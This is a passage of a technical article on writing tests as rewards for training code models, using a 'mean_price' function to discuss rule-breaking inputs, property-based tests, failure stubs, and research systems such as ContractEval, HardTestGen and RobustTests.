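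For one problem, the highest-scoring test was the one described earlier, which required 0 for an empty list. Eight programs passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so its score was 8/11, or 0.73. If crashes had counted as failures, the score would have been 8/72, or 0.11. The function's name, `zero_count`, suggests a count, for which 0 would be natural, but the reference solution crashes on an empty list, so the right behaviour was undefined.

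TiCoder can accept "undefined" as an answer, but a pass-or-fail reward has no such option. Suppose the 80 programs were attempts in one training group and this test alone set the reward. The 8 programs that return 0 would each have an advantage of 3.0, and the other 72 would have −0.33. If a different designer thought an empty list should cause an error and accepted any exception, the 61 programs that crash would each have an advantage of 0.56, and the 8 that return 0 would drop to −1.79. The designer's choice would therefore determine whether training pushes the model toward returning 0 or toward crashing.

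The task doesn't indicate which designer wrote the test. At best, the model can learn to guess which convention most of its test writers, whether people or models, prefer. If many tests required 0 for an empty list, the model might learn to return 0 for anything empty, including a list of prices.

Designers may also be tempted to keep this kind of test because the programs disagree on it. GRPO provides a training signal only when attempts at the same task earn different rewards, so a designer may well look for tests that some attempts pass and others fail. Such a search will find real bugs, but also cases where the task doesn't specify what the function should do. A majority vote wouldn't settle those cases either. The 61 crashes probably happened because most of the programs lacked a check, which isn't evidence that callers want a crash.

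Asking people to approve generated tests may not catch the wrong ones. In a study with 15 programmers, one task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. All the participants who saw a test requiring 0 for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` correctly approved it. When the researchers hid the answer and asked participants to supply it, half said 3. The researchers warn that people might not have noticed if the generated test had wrongly required 3. A plausible suggestion is likely to be even more persuasive when an input has no right answer, so designers should decide how the function should handle such inputs before they look at generated tests.

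### A procedure for undecided cases

For each bad input, the designer can write a rule into the task, accept any reasonable form of rejection, or drop the test. It makes sense to consider them in that order:

1. **Write the rule into the task** if there is a particular behaviour that a real caller would want. The model and the grader then work from the same instruction. Researchers have measured how much stating such rules changes the code that models write, and automated checks can look for tests that don't match the instruction. A public test can also convey a rule, but one example leaves the model to guess how far the rule extends.
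2. **Accept any reasonable form of rejection** if a normal-looking result would clearly mislead the caller but the exact error doesn't matter. When a function can't download prices because the server doesn't answer, a timeout error, a connection error and the library's own exception are all fine, while an empty list of prices is not. The designer should list the acceptable forms in advance.
3. **Drop the test** if the input is the caller's responsibility, or if competent programmers could disagree about whether it is bad at all.

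A test that accepts any exception can be too lenient. On `[]`, a one-line mean function would pass because it divides by zero, and an explicit check would earn no extra reward. Where the difference matters, the designer should write a rule. Dropping a test loses some coverage, but that is usually better than keeping one with an arbitrary answer, which training would reinforce every time the task came up.

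The `mean_price` task calls for a written rule, since a negative price otherwise produces an ordinary-looking mean. The completed instruction is: "Return the mean of a list of prices. Raise `ValueError` if the list is empty or contains a negative price." The following program satisfies it:

```python
def mean_price(prices):
    if not prices or min(prices) < 0:
        raise ValueError("need at least one price, and none below zero")
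    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

In Meyer's terms, the function is now responsible for handling these lists. It must raise a `ValueError` for each of them, so a test can require one for `[]`, `[-3, 5]` and `[5, -3]`. The function must still return 2 for `[0, 4]`, because zero isn't negative.

The tests should check only what the instruction requires. They shouldn't check the wording of the error message, and they should accept subclasses of `ValueError`. For example, Python's `statistics.mean` raises `StatisticsError`, a subclass of `ValueError`, for an empty list, so a program that relies on it for that case follows the rule. The instruction still doesn't cover `["2", "4"]`. One programmer might raise a `TypeError` and another might convert the text to numbers and return 3, so the designer should either add a rule for that input or leave it out of the tests.

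## Writing tests whose inputs break the rules

The instruction for `mean_price` now requires a `ValueError` if the list is empty or contains a negative price. To test those rules, a designer needs inputs that break them, and existing test suites contain few. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, ran the test suites of 25 Python projects and recorded the errors that occurred. Among functions that raised an error at least once, the median function did so in one call in ten. Python's own tests called `monthrange`, which looks up the number of days in a month, 221 times but gave it an invalid month 3 times.

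Even these counts overstate how often the suites test bad input, because an error inside a function can be part of its normal behavior. One function in the web framework Flask triggers a `ValueError` in 441 of 448 calls, catches it and returns `False`, which is the right answer. A robustness test should therefore check what reaches the caller and ignore errors that the function handles internally.

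### Breaking one rule at a time

EvalPlus used assertions to discard rule-breaking inputs. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *ContractEval*, used the same assertions to create such inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model, o4-mini, translates each assertion into a logical constraint. A fixed template represents Python's numbers, text, true/false values and nested lists in a form that a solver can process.
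2. The pipeline chooses which rules to break. A task with n rules has 2^n − 1 possible choices, so three rules give seven.
3. For each choice, an SMT solver looks for an input that breaks the chosen rules and keeps all the others. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The solver either finds values that meet a set of logical conditions or shows that none exist.)
4. The pipeline runs the reference solution on each input twice, without its assertions and then with them. It keeps the input only if the unchecked run finishes normally and the checked run fails the intended assertion.

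With the assertions `len(prices) > 0` and `all(p >= 0 for p in prices)`, `mean_price` has three possible choices, and only one produces a usable test:

| Rule to break | Input | Reference without checks | Reference with checks | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not empty | `[]` | Stops with a `ZeroDivisionError` | Fails the intended assertion | No |
| No negative prices | `[-1]` | Returns −1 | Fails the intended assertion | Yes |
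| Both | None exists, since an empty list has no negative price | | | No |

The filter removes `[]` because a program that crashes on it may or may not contain a check. `[-1]` is more informative, since code without a check returns −1 instead of raising an error. Haeri and Ghelichi saw the same difference with a function that splits a list into chunks of a given size, which must be at least 1. Their test writer tried a size of 0, which raises an error even in unchecked code, and so missed a bug that only a size of −1 would have revealed.

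The filter is stricter than necessary for a reward, though. The instruction for `mean_price` requires a `ValueError`, which unchecked code doesn't raise on `[]`, so the designer should keep both inputs. In ContractEval, 55 of 419 tasks had no input that passed the filter, which left 364.

Lim and colleagues also asked o4-mini to write rule-breaking inputs without the solver. They scored each input by dividing the number of rules it broke as intended by the number it broke or was meant to break. An input meant to break one rule would score 1/2 if it broke that rule and one other. The solver pipeline averaged 84.92% and o4-mini 72.69%. One task required a list whose items were all text and all made of digits. When asked to break only the text rule, o4-mini wrote `[123, "456"]`. No input can break only that rule, because Python can't run the digit check on a number. A person can easily write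 inputs that break the two rules of `mean_price`, so a solver is mainly useful when a task has several rules that depend on one another.

### What ContractEval found

Lim and colleagues tested five open models, each with roughly 12 to 15 billion parameters, under three prompts. The standard prompt was the original task description, another also stated the rules in words, and a third added a few rule-breaking inputs with the error they should cause. Each cell below gives pass@1, the percentage of tasks solved on a single try, followed by the percentage of rule-breaking inputs that the programs rejected.

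| Model | Standard prompt | Rules stated | Rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 80.81 / 0 | 73.29 / 27.24 | 70.87 / 52.66 |
| Gemma 3 | 81.76 / 0 | 74.75 / 22.69 | 69.56 / 48.54 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.39 / 0 | 71.29 / 40.71 | 72.99 / 50.73 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 75.97 / 0 | 70.83 / 38.24 | 73.21 / 50.94 |
| Qwen3 | 74.79 / 0 | 70.62 / 24.29 | 69.65 / 51.83 |

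Under the standard prompt, the programs solved 75% to 82% of the tasks but rejected none of the rule-breaking inputs. Stating the rules raised the rejection rate to between 23% and 41%, and adding examples raised it to between 49% and 53%. Even then, only about 51% to 59% of the programs that passed every ordinary test rejected every rule-breaking input.

Pass@1 fell for every model when the prompt included rules. Lim and colleagues suggest that the model's effort is divided between solving the task and enforcing the rules. In one case they describe, a function must square the numbers at certain positions in a list and cube those at others. With the examples in the prompt, the model wrote correct type checks but didn't square the number at position 0. A faulty check that rejected permitted inputs would also lower pass@1, and the scores don't separate the two causes.

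When the researchers had models write the function first and add the checks in a second turn, Phi-4-reasoning-plus avoided the loss. It reached a pass@1 of 77.42%, above its score with the standard prompt, and still rejected 48.52% of the rule-breaking inputs. The other four models stayed below their standard scores.

The 0% figures depend on what counts as a rejection, which the paper defines in two ways. Its introduction requires an `AssertionError`, while its formal definition of the score also accepts an "explicit rejection". Under the stricter definition, a program that raised a `ValueError` for `[-1]` would get no credit for it. The standard prompt doesn't specify an `AssertionError`, so a model would have to guess which error to raise. The examples show which one, and this may account for part of the gain from including them. The results are good evidence that models follow input rules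 more often when the prompt spells them out, but weaker evidence that they write careless code by default.

ContractEval also covers only prompting, not training on these tests, so its results can't show what a reward would achieve. They do suggest a problem with leaving the rules out of a training prompt, because if every attempt fails the robustness tests, those tests give no attempt an advantage over the others. With the rules in the prompt, some attempts would probably pass.

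### Wrong types and missing values

ContractEval's filter removes many inputs of the wrong type, since unchecked code often crashes on them. A designer can write these tests separately by starting with a valid call and replacing one value at a time. In the Ballista project, Kropp and colleagues kept the effort low by building tests from the data types of a function's parameters, not from what the function does. The same list of awkward values can then be reused for every function that takes that type.

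Some wrong types crash the completed `mean_price`, but others give a plausible number:

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| `None` | `ValueError`, because the emptiness check also catches `None` |
| `[2, None]` | `TypeError`, from comparing `None` with a number |
| `[True, False]` | 0.5, because Python treats true and false as 1 and 0 |
| `{2: "tea", 4: "coffee"}` | 3, the mean of the dictionary's keys |
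| `[2, nan]` | `nan`, a special "not a number" value that often marks missing data |

A test that checked only for crashes would fail the function on `[2, None]`, even though the error at least alerts the caller to the problem. It would pass the function on the dictionary, which produces a meaningless average. The assertion should require an error of a permitted type. If the instruction is "raise `TypeError` if any item is not a number", the test should require a `TypeError`. If the instruction is only to reject such lists, the test should accept either `TypeError` or `ValueError`. In both cases, the test should also check that the caller's list is unchanged.

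Missing values need their own rule because reasonable programs handle them differently. The data library pandas skips `nan` when it computes a mean, while Python's `statistics.mean` returns `nan`.

### Random inputs

In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and checks that a general statement, called the property, holds for all of them. Such a test needs a generator to produce the inputs and an oracle to check each result, as Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. The usual Python tool, Hypothesis, tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it searches for a smaller input that still fails, so a programmer might see a list of two items instead of forty.

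These tools normally avoid rule-breaking inputs. Naziri and colleagues define the generator as something that should draw only valid inputs, and they note that a failure on an invalid one is usually a false alarm. The instructions for the testing agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) similarly limit it to inputs that the code expects. To test a rule, the designer therefore needs a separate generator that always breaks it:

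```python
import pytest
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

price = st.floats(min_value=0, max_value=1000)
negative = st.floats(min_value=-1000, max_value=-0.01)

@given(st.lists(price), negative, st.lists(price))
def test_negative_price(before, bad, after):
    prices = before + [bad] + after
    original = list(prices)
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        mean_price(prices)
    assert prices == original
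```

This test puts one negative price somewhere among any number of permitted ones, then checks that the function raises the named error and leaves the list unchanged. A more general generator can find bugs that nobody thought of, including bugs in the reference solution. If `price` were `st.floats()`, Hypothesis could also draw `nan`, and the test could fail on `[nan, -3]`. The completed `mean_price` checks for negative prices with `min(prices) < 0`. Every comparison with `nan` is false, so `min` returns the `nan` at the front and the function misses the −3. Replacing that condition with `any(p < 0 for p in prices)` fixes the bug.

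Random inputs are less useful when a bug requires an unusual combination of values. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger most of these bugs, so a model had to read the documentation and write a generator that produced the right kind of input. When told to use Hypothesis, models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. These bugs occur on permitted inputs, but the same difficulty applies to rules that relate several values, such as a start date that must precede an end date.

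The oracle also has to come from a written rule. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write property-based tests from a short task description, and the tests caught 28 of 30 faulty programs. But 2 of the 15 sets of tests also rejected the trusted reference solution, because they required a Roman-numeral function to refuse "IIII" when the rules prohibited only invalid characters.

*Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that a programmer can't fit an implementation to the tool's samples in advance, because the tool draws them when the test runs. In training, however, two identical attempts could earn different rewards if one was tested on harder inputs. The designer can avoid that by testing every attempt in a group on the same inputs and drawing new ones the next time the task comes up.

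### Failing files, networks and libraries

Error-handling code deserves its own tests because bugs in it can cause severe failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015) examined 198 user-reported failures in large distributed systems. Incorrect handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of the catastrophic ones. Some of the handlers were empty or contained only a "TODO" comment.

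To test such code, the designer replaces the outside service with a stand-in, called a stub, that fails on command. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gives the example of a payment function whose stub times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second, which tests whether the function retries. Suppose a version of `mean_price` downloads its list by calling `fetch()`. The instruction says to try once more after a timeout and to let a second `TimeoutError` reach the caller. Three tests cover this:

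| What the stub does | Required outcome | Required number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Returns `[2, 4]` | 3 | 1 |
| Times out, then returns `[2, 4]` | 3 | 2 |
| Times out twice | `TimeoutError` | 2 |

The number of calls matters because a function that always downloads twice would otherwise pass the first two tests. The last test catches a function that hides the failure by returning 0.

Functions that write data need a further check on what they leave behind. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, tested 9,100 programs that ten models wrote for 24 everyday server tasks, such as refunding an order. They used the following procedure:

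1. Run the program normally and continue only if it works.
2. Find every point at which it writes to a database, changes a file or sends an email.
3. Start again and make the program fail just before one of those points, either by raising the error that the call would raise or by ending the process.
4. Run the program again with the same arguments, as an operator would after a failed job.
5. Inspect the data for half-finished changes and repeated work.

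In one case, a refund function credits the customer with 50 and then marks the order as refunded. If it fails between the two steps, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so a second run pays another 50. A test that stopped at the first error would miss the double payment. The test has to check that after the second run there is only one credit of 50 and the order is marked as refunded.

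The database settings can hide this bug. By default, Python's SQLite library groups the writes into a transaction, so a crash undoes the unfinished credit. In "autocommit" mode, it saves each write immediately. Of the database programs that never left half-finished changes in the default mode, 54% left them in autocommit mode. Mahmud and colleagues therefore recommend testing in both modes, since a pass in the default mode may be due to the library rather than the program. They also had to hold the clock constant, because some programs used the time to build labels that were meant to be unique and behaved differently when the second run came a second later.

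The ordinary prompts in the study didn't mention crashes or the database mode, so the failures under those prompts don't show that the models ignored an instruction. The prompts used with a reward would need to state the requirement. When the researchers explicitly asked for crash safety, every model improved.

### How reliably models write preconditions

All these tests depend on knowing the rules, and writing rules by hand for thousands of training tasks would be slow. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 15 models can write them. For each of 2,347 programming problems, a model read the description and wrote two checking functions: a precondition, which had to accept permitted inputs and reject forbidden ones, and a postcondition, which had to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. To find out which inputs were permitted, the researchers submitted them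 to the website that hosts the problems. Of the inputs the site rejected, 41.0% had values out of range, 39.2% had the wrong type or format, 16.4% had the wrong size or shape, and 3.4% broke a rule that related several inputs.

The best model, GPT-5-mini, got every collected case right on 48.6% of the problems. Its checks accepted every valid case on 81.9% of the problems but rejected every invalid case on only 61.6%, so they were more often too loose than too strict. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The score is demanding because one mistake in either function fails the whole problem. Still, writing checks was clearly harder than writing solutions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 91.3% of the same problems but wrote fully correct checks for 41.8%.

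The best result on 500 issues from real software projects was 20.2%, and the models more often rejected valid behaviour on these issues. Part of the difficulty was attaching the checks to the right place in the code. When the researchers did this for GPT-5-mini, its score on 198 of the issues rose from 24.2% to 59.6%.

A precondition that is too loose treats some forbidden inputs as permitted, so the training system gets fewer tests. One that is too strict is probably worse, because it would produce tests that require an error on inputs the function should handle. Training on those tests would teach the model to reject such inputs, which is called over-rejection.

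Models also tend to copy the rules from existing code. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2026) gave four coding agents a written requirement and a reference solution, and asked for tests that would accept any correct program. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and many of the tests rejected programs that differed from the reference in ways the requirement allowed. When the reference was wrong, the success rate fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026), 11.1% of 675 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol kept a test with a faulty expectation, such as accepting whatever a malformed input produced.

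It is therefore safer to write the rules first and have the model write tests from them without seeing the code. Haeri and Ghelichi found that such tests caught 27 of 30 faulty programs when the rules were in a paragraph, and all 30 when the model wrote one test for each rule on a list. When the model had to plan its own tests without the rules, its tests caught 2.

### A small suite for `mean_price`

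A suite that contained only rule-breaking inputs would give full marks to a function that raised `ValueError` every time. Each one therefore needs a permitted neighbour, an input that differs as little as possible but should produce an answer:

```python
import pytest

PAIRS = [
    # breaks a rule   neighbour     its mean
    ([],              [0],          0),
    ([-1],            [1],          1),
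    ([-3, 5],         [3, 5],       4),
    ([5, -3],         [5, 3],       4),
    ([4, -2, 6],      [4, 2, 6],    4),
    ([-0.5, 2],       [0, 2],       1),
]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("bad, good, mean", PAIRS)
def test_pair(bad, good, mean):
    bad_before, good_before = list(bad), list(good)
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        mean_price(bad)
    assert mean_price(good) == pytest.approx(mean)
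    assert bad == bad_before and good == good_before
```

The suite counts a pair as passed only if the function handles both inputs correctly. `pytest.raises` accepts subclasses of `ValueError`, and `pytest.approx` allows for small rounding differences. The pairs separate the correct function from several plausible mistakes:

| Version of `mean_price` | Pairs passed | Why it fails the others |
|---|---|---|
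| One-line mean with no checks | 0 of 6 | Never raises `ValueError` |
| Always raises `ValueError` | 0 of 6 | Rejects every neighbour |
| Rejects an empty list or a negative mean | 2 of 6 | Misses a negative price when the mean is positive |
| Rejects an empty list or a negative first price | 4 of 6 | Misses −3 in `[5, -3]` and −2 in `[4, -2, 6]` |
| Rejects an empty list or any price of zero or less | 4 of 6 | Rejects `[0]` and `[0, 2]` |
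| Returns 0 for an empty list, rejects negative prices | 5 of 6 | Hides the missing data |
| The completed function | 6 of 6 | |

The neighbours include zero, the lowest permitted price, so that `[0]` and `[0, 2]` catch code that uses `<=` where it should use `<`. The bug on `[nan, -3]` doesn't fit the format, because its natural neighbour, `[nan, 3]`, has no agreed answer until the designer writes a rule for missing values.

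## Writing harder tests with permitted inputs

The completed `mean_price` handles all six pairs correctly but returns infinity for `[1e308, 1e308]`, whose mean is 1e308. This list breaks no rule, so a suite built around rule-breaking inputs is unlikely to include it.

The hard part of writing tests with permitted inputs is finding the few inputs that make a plausible program fail. The designer also needs a reference solution that is correct on extreme inputs. If the one-line mean were the reference, its sum would overflow on very large numbers, and the test would require infinity as the answer.

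Most work on this problem uses tasks from programming competitions, where programs often give the right answers but take too long. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, the dataset behind AlphaCode, are correct but too slow for the competitions' own tests. In APPS, another dataset, 60% of the programs that pass are wrong.

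### Four kinds of input

HardTestGen, the system in that paper, relies on a simple observation. A language model can't reliably write out a valid list of 100,000 numbers, but it can write a short program that prints one. Three of the four generators are therefore programs:

| Generator | What the model writes | Inputs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Small inputs | The inputs themselves, modelled on the examples in the task | 10 |
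| Random | A program that draws random values within the task's limits | 20 |
| One per class of output | A program for each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no" | 10 per class |
| Adversarial | A program for each way in which a flawed solution might fail | 10 per way |

A problem gets either random inputs or inputs for each class of output, not both.

One competition problem shows why random inputs aren't enough. A player starts on any square in a row of up to 100,000 squares of various heights and can keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves. A slow program tries each starting square in turn and counts how far the player gets. On random heights, a higher square soon stops the player, so the program makes fewer than two comparisons per starting square on average. If the heights fall steadily from left to right,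 every run continues to the end of the row, and the program needs about 5 billion comparisons. The slow program passed the small and random tests and exceeded the time limit only on a steadily falling row produced by the adversarial generator.

Adversarial inputs can also be small. Another problem asks whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "yes" for every even number is wrong only for 2. A generator for the "no" class could return only odd numbers and never expose the mistake. HardTestGen's prompt uses this problem to illustrate an adversarial generator, one that always returns 2.

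HardTestGen then filters the inputs with a model-written validator, a program that checks them against the task's rules, and runs up to eight human-written solutions on the inputs that pass. It requires two of those solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. For 6.6% of the problems, every supposedly correct solution was wrong. The system produced tests for 82% of about 32,500 problems, averaging 39 tests each, and cost $0.23 per problem.

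### What the stricter tests catch

The table gives the precision and recall that He and colleagues report for programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for 1,253 problems. Precision is the share of correct programs among those that pass the tests, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of correct programs that pass, so false negatives lower it. TACO is another existing dataset, and "harder problems" are those at level 4 or above on a seven-level scale.

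| Tests | Precision | Recall | Precision on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| HardTestGen, small inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| With random or per-class inputs added | 64.7% | 92.0% | 47.7% |
| With adversarial inputs added as well | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

On the harder problems, 92% of the programs that passed the small inputs were wrong. Adding the adversarial inputs raised average precision by more than 14 points and barely lowered recall. Across all the paper's comparisons, precision and recall each rose by about 11 points on average. An earlier version, *HardTests*, gave a larger recall gain of 17.5 points.

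HardTestGen's tests lose their advantage in precision on programs that people wrote. TACO's tests were slightly more precise on these programs, at 81.5% against 79.1%, although their recall was much lower. Speed is probably the reason, since 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs people wrote. The benefit of HardTestGen's tests would probably also be smaller for functions like `mean_price`, because almost any sensible version is fast.

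Code coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that the tests run, is a poor guide to whether the tests will catch such faults. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor has only two branches, one for when the division leaves no remainder and one for when the function calls itself again. A couple of easy inputs cover both. The slowest inputs for their size are consecutive Fibonacci numbers, such as 34 and 21, and HardTestGen's adversarial generator produced pairs of this kind.

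He and colleagues also compared HardTestGen with SymPrompt, which aims for high coverage. HardTestGen caught all 36 slow programs in a sample of 163, while SymPrompt's tests caused no timeouts among them. But on one problem, HardTestGen's large inputs also made the only correct program exceed the time limit. Designers should therefore time several correct programs on the largest inputs before setting a limit.

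To find out whether stricter tests improve training, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems with an all-or-nothing reward. One run used TACO's tests and the other used HardTestGen's. They then tried both models on 105 other problems:

| Model | Solved on a single try | Solved at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
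| Trained with HardTestGen's tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

The results favour the stricter tests, but the evidence is weak. With ten tries, the two trained models differ by 8 problems, and each suite had only one training run.

### Starting from wrong programs

HardTestGen asks the model to imagine how a solution might fail. Some later systems show the model actual wrong programs. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, run a first set of tests on solutions known to be correct or wrong, tell the model which ones the tests misjudged, and have it revise its generator. After several rounds, the tests accept 89.37% of the correct solutions and reject 90.89% of the wrong ones. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) similarly asks a model for a generator that makes as many near-miss solutions as possible fail while the reference still passes, and tells it not to tailor the generator to a single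 bug.

RobustTests, the system in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, has a model write the wrong programs as well. Despite the name, it produces stricter correctness tests, not robustness tests, because every input is meant to obey the task's rules. The same is true of HardTestGen. RobustTests works in five steps:

1. Collect nearly correct programs. A model writes subtly faulty solutions, and the system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. If several programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, it keeps one of them.
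2. Ask for inputs that break them. The model sees the task, the reference solution and a batch of faulty programs, and writes tests that the reference should pass and at least one faulty program should fail.
3. Discard inputs that violate the task's constraints, using a model-written validator.
4. Recompute the answers with the reference solution, since the model's own answers are often wrong. Discard any test that catches none of the faulty programs.
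5. Keep a varied subset. A clustering algorithm groups tests that catch similar sets of faulty programs, and the system takes one test from each group in turn until it has enough.

The three wrong attempts at `mean_price` from the first example can serve as the faulty programs. Each fails at least one of the original five tests, and no two fail the same ones. Suppose the model then proposes six inputs:

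| Input | Right mean | Rounded-down mean | Midpoint | Memorised answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[-1, 2]` | None | – | – | – | Discarded: breaks a rule |
| `[5, 5]` | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Discarded: catches nothing |
| `[1, 2]` | 1.5 | 1 (caught) | 1.5 | 5 (caught) | Group A |
| `[4, 5]` | 4.5 | 4 (caught) | 4.5 | 5 (caught) | Group A |
| `[1, 1, 4]` | 2 | 2 | 2.5 (caught) | 5 (caught) | Group B |
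| `[0, 1, 2, 7]` | 2.5 | 2 (caught) | 3.5 (caught) | 5 (caught) | Group C |

With room for three tests, the system would keep one from each group, so it would not keep both `[1, 2]` and `[4, 5]`. A designer can still put the discarded `[-1, 2]` in a separate robustness suite if the task has a rule for negative prices.

In its first step, RobustTests discards any program that passes all the existing tests, because those tests can't distinguish it from a correct one. If the original suite hadn't included `[0.5, 1.5, 4]`, this step would have discarded the midpoint program, even though the new tests should catch programs like it. The filter also sets a low bar for "nearly correct", since a program qualifies by passing one test in a hundred.

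### Better tests and partial credit

The researchers used RobustTests to train Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 competition problems, with roughly 40 tests per problem. The reward was 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the fraction passed in all other cases. A program that passed 36 of 40 tests would earn 0.09.

The trained model scored 68.39% on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition problems. Training with the original tests, from the expanded dataset CodeContests+, gave 65.41%. The best rival, CodeContests-O, reached 66.21%. The researchers' own version of HardTestGen scored 65.25%, no better than the original tests, so HardTestGen's advantage over TACO doesn't seem to hold when the starting tests are stronger.

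This comparison favours RobustTests because the rivals all used an all-or-nothing reward. Further runs separate the effect of the tests from that of partial credit:

| Tests | All-or-nothing reward | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41% | 66.30% |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02% | 67.21% |
| RobustTests | 67.84% | 68.39% |

Better tests account for 2.43 points of the total gain and partial credit for the remaining 0.55. When both test sets use an all-or-nothing reward, the lead over CodeContests-O shrinks from 2.18 points to 1.63. The paper gives a single score for each setup, so a difference of half a point could be due to chance.

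Much of the gain from better tests came from choosing them well. Selecting a varied subset of the original tests, without writing new ones, raised the model's score by 1.50 points over the original setup, to 66.91%. Writing new tests without the clustering step gave 66.82%. A designer who already has a large suite could therefore try selecting from it first, although the clustering still needs a pool of faulty programs.

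Partial credit helped most without the validator, when the suite contained more bad tests. A correct program that fails one bad test out of 40 gets nothing under an all-or-nothing reward, but with partial credit it gets 0.0975, more than a program that fails several tests.

The reward also avoids one problem with the plain fraction of tests passed, provided that at least one attempt solves the problem. For the four original attempts at `mean_price`, the rewards are 1.1, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. The one-line mean has an advantage of 1.73, and the midpoint program has −0.55, compared with 0.23 under the plain fraction. But if the one-line mean is missing from the group, the other three have advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, the same as with the plain fraction, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and this cancels the factor of 0.1. On problems that no attempt solves, this reward can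 still reinforce an approach that won't lead to a solution. The cancellation may also explain why the model did about equally well when the researchers varied the factor from 0.05 to 0.20, but clearly worse when they set it to zero.

### Invalid tests that slip through

The model generated about 200 tests per problem, and the validator rejected around 30% of them as invalid. The researchers checked the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were also invalid. At that rate, a suite of 40 would contain about four invalid tests, any of which could make a correct program fail.

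One of the paper's examples shows how a validator misses them. The task gives a network of points joined by edges, with no loops, and each point's total distance to all the others. The program must work out the length of each edge. In a valid input, every length is a positive whole number. The validator rejected an input with a total of 0, which is outside the permitted range, but accepted one with eight points in a line whose first two totals were 32 and 28.

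Moving from the first point to the second shortens the distance to seven points and lengthens it to one, so the total falls by six times the length of the first edge. The edge's length would have to be 4/6, which isn't a whole number. The reference solution returned 0 for it, and this became the expected answer. The validator had checked the range of the totals and the shape of the network, but not whether any valid lengths could produce those totals.

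The paper's sample of a successful test has the same fault, apparently unnoticed. It has six points in a line, and the first two totals are 15 and 12, so the first edge would have to be 3/4. Recomputing the answer with the reference can't repair such a test, because it has no right answer.

A stricter suite may be worth using even if it wrongly rejects some programs. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-generation experiment that added random errors to the rewards. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At the same combined error rate, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most of them accepted wrong ones. Unlike random errors, though, invalid tests can reject the same correct approach every time.

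### Training a test writer against current errors

RobustTests writes its tests before training starts, but a model's mistakes change as it learns. Xu and colleagues train one model as both solver and test writer, so that the tests change along with its mistakes. As the solver, the model writes programs, which the system scores with the dataset's own tests. As the test writer, it receives a task and one of the solver's recent programs, and must produce a test input and its correct output.

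In the first stage, a test earns 1 if the reference solution gives the same output and the test isn't copied from the task's examples. In the second stage, the writer sees only programs that have failed at least one of the dataset's tests, and its test must also make that program fail. A crash or timeout counts as a failure if the reference runs normally. Suppose the program is the midpoint version of `mean_price`:

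| Proposed test | First-stage reward | Second-stage reward |
|---|---|---|
| `[6, 8]` should give 7 | 1 | 0, because the midpoint is also 7 |
| `[1, 1, 4]` should give 2 | 1 | 1, because the midpoint is 2.5 |
| `[1, 1, 4]` should give 3 | 0 | 0, because the reference returns 2 |

The system uses only programs from recent training steps. If the solver stopped writing midpoint programs and started rounding the mean down, `[1, 1, 4]` would no longer earn a reward in the second stage, and the writer would have to find an input like `[1, 2]`.

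Starting directly with the second stage works badly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model received almost no reward for many steps, because it had to predict the right output and find a flaw at the same time. The researchers therefore switched stages once about 75% of the tests agreed with the reference. Reaching that level took 200 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

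One of the resulting tests concerns a football match. Given the score at a few moments, a program must find the largest number of times the scoreboard could have shown a draw. For scores of 0–0, 2–2 and 3–3, the answer is 4, since the match could also have passed through 1–1. The wrong program returned 5 because it counted 2–2 twice.

Learning to write tests seems to help the model write code. After the same number of training steps, the smaller model solved 20.63% of LiveCodeBench problems on a single try, compared with 18.53% when it trained only on writing code. The second stage probably isn't the reason for this gain, since the larger model solved 24.23% of TACO problems on a single try with the first-stage reward throughout and 24.09% with both stages. The second stage was more useful for choosing among finished programs. When the model picked the best of 16 programs using public tests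 and tests it had written, it scored 39.40% with both stages and 36.70% with only the first.

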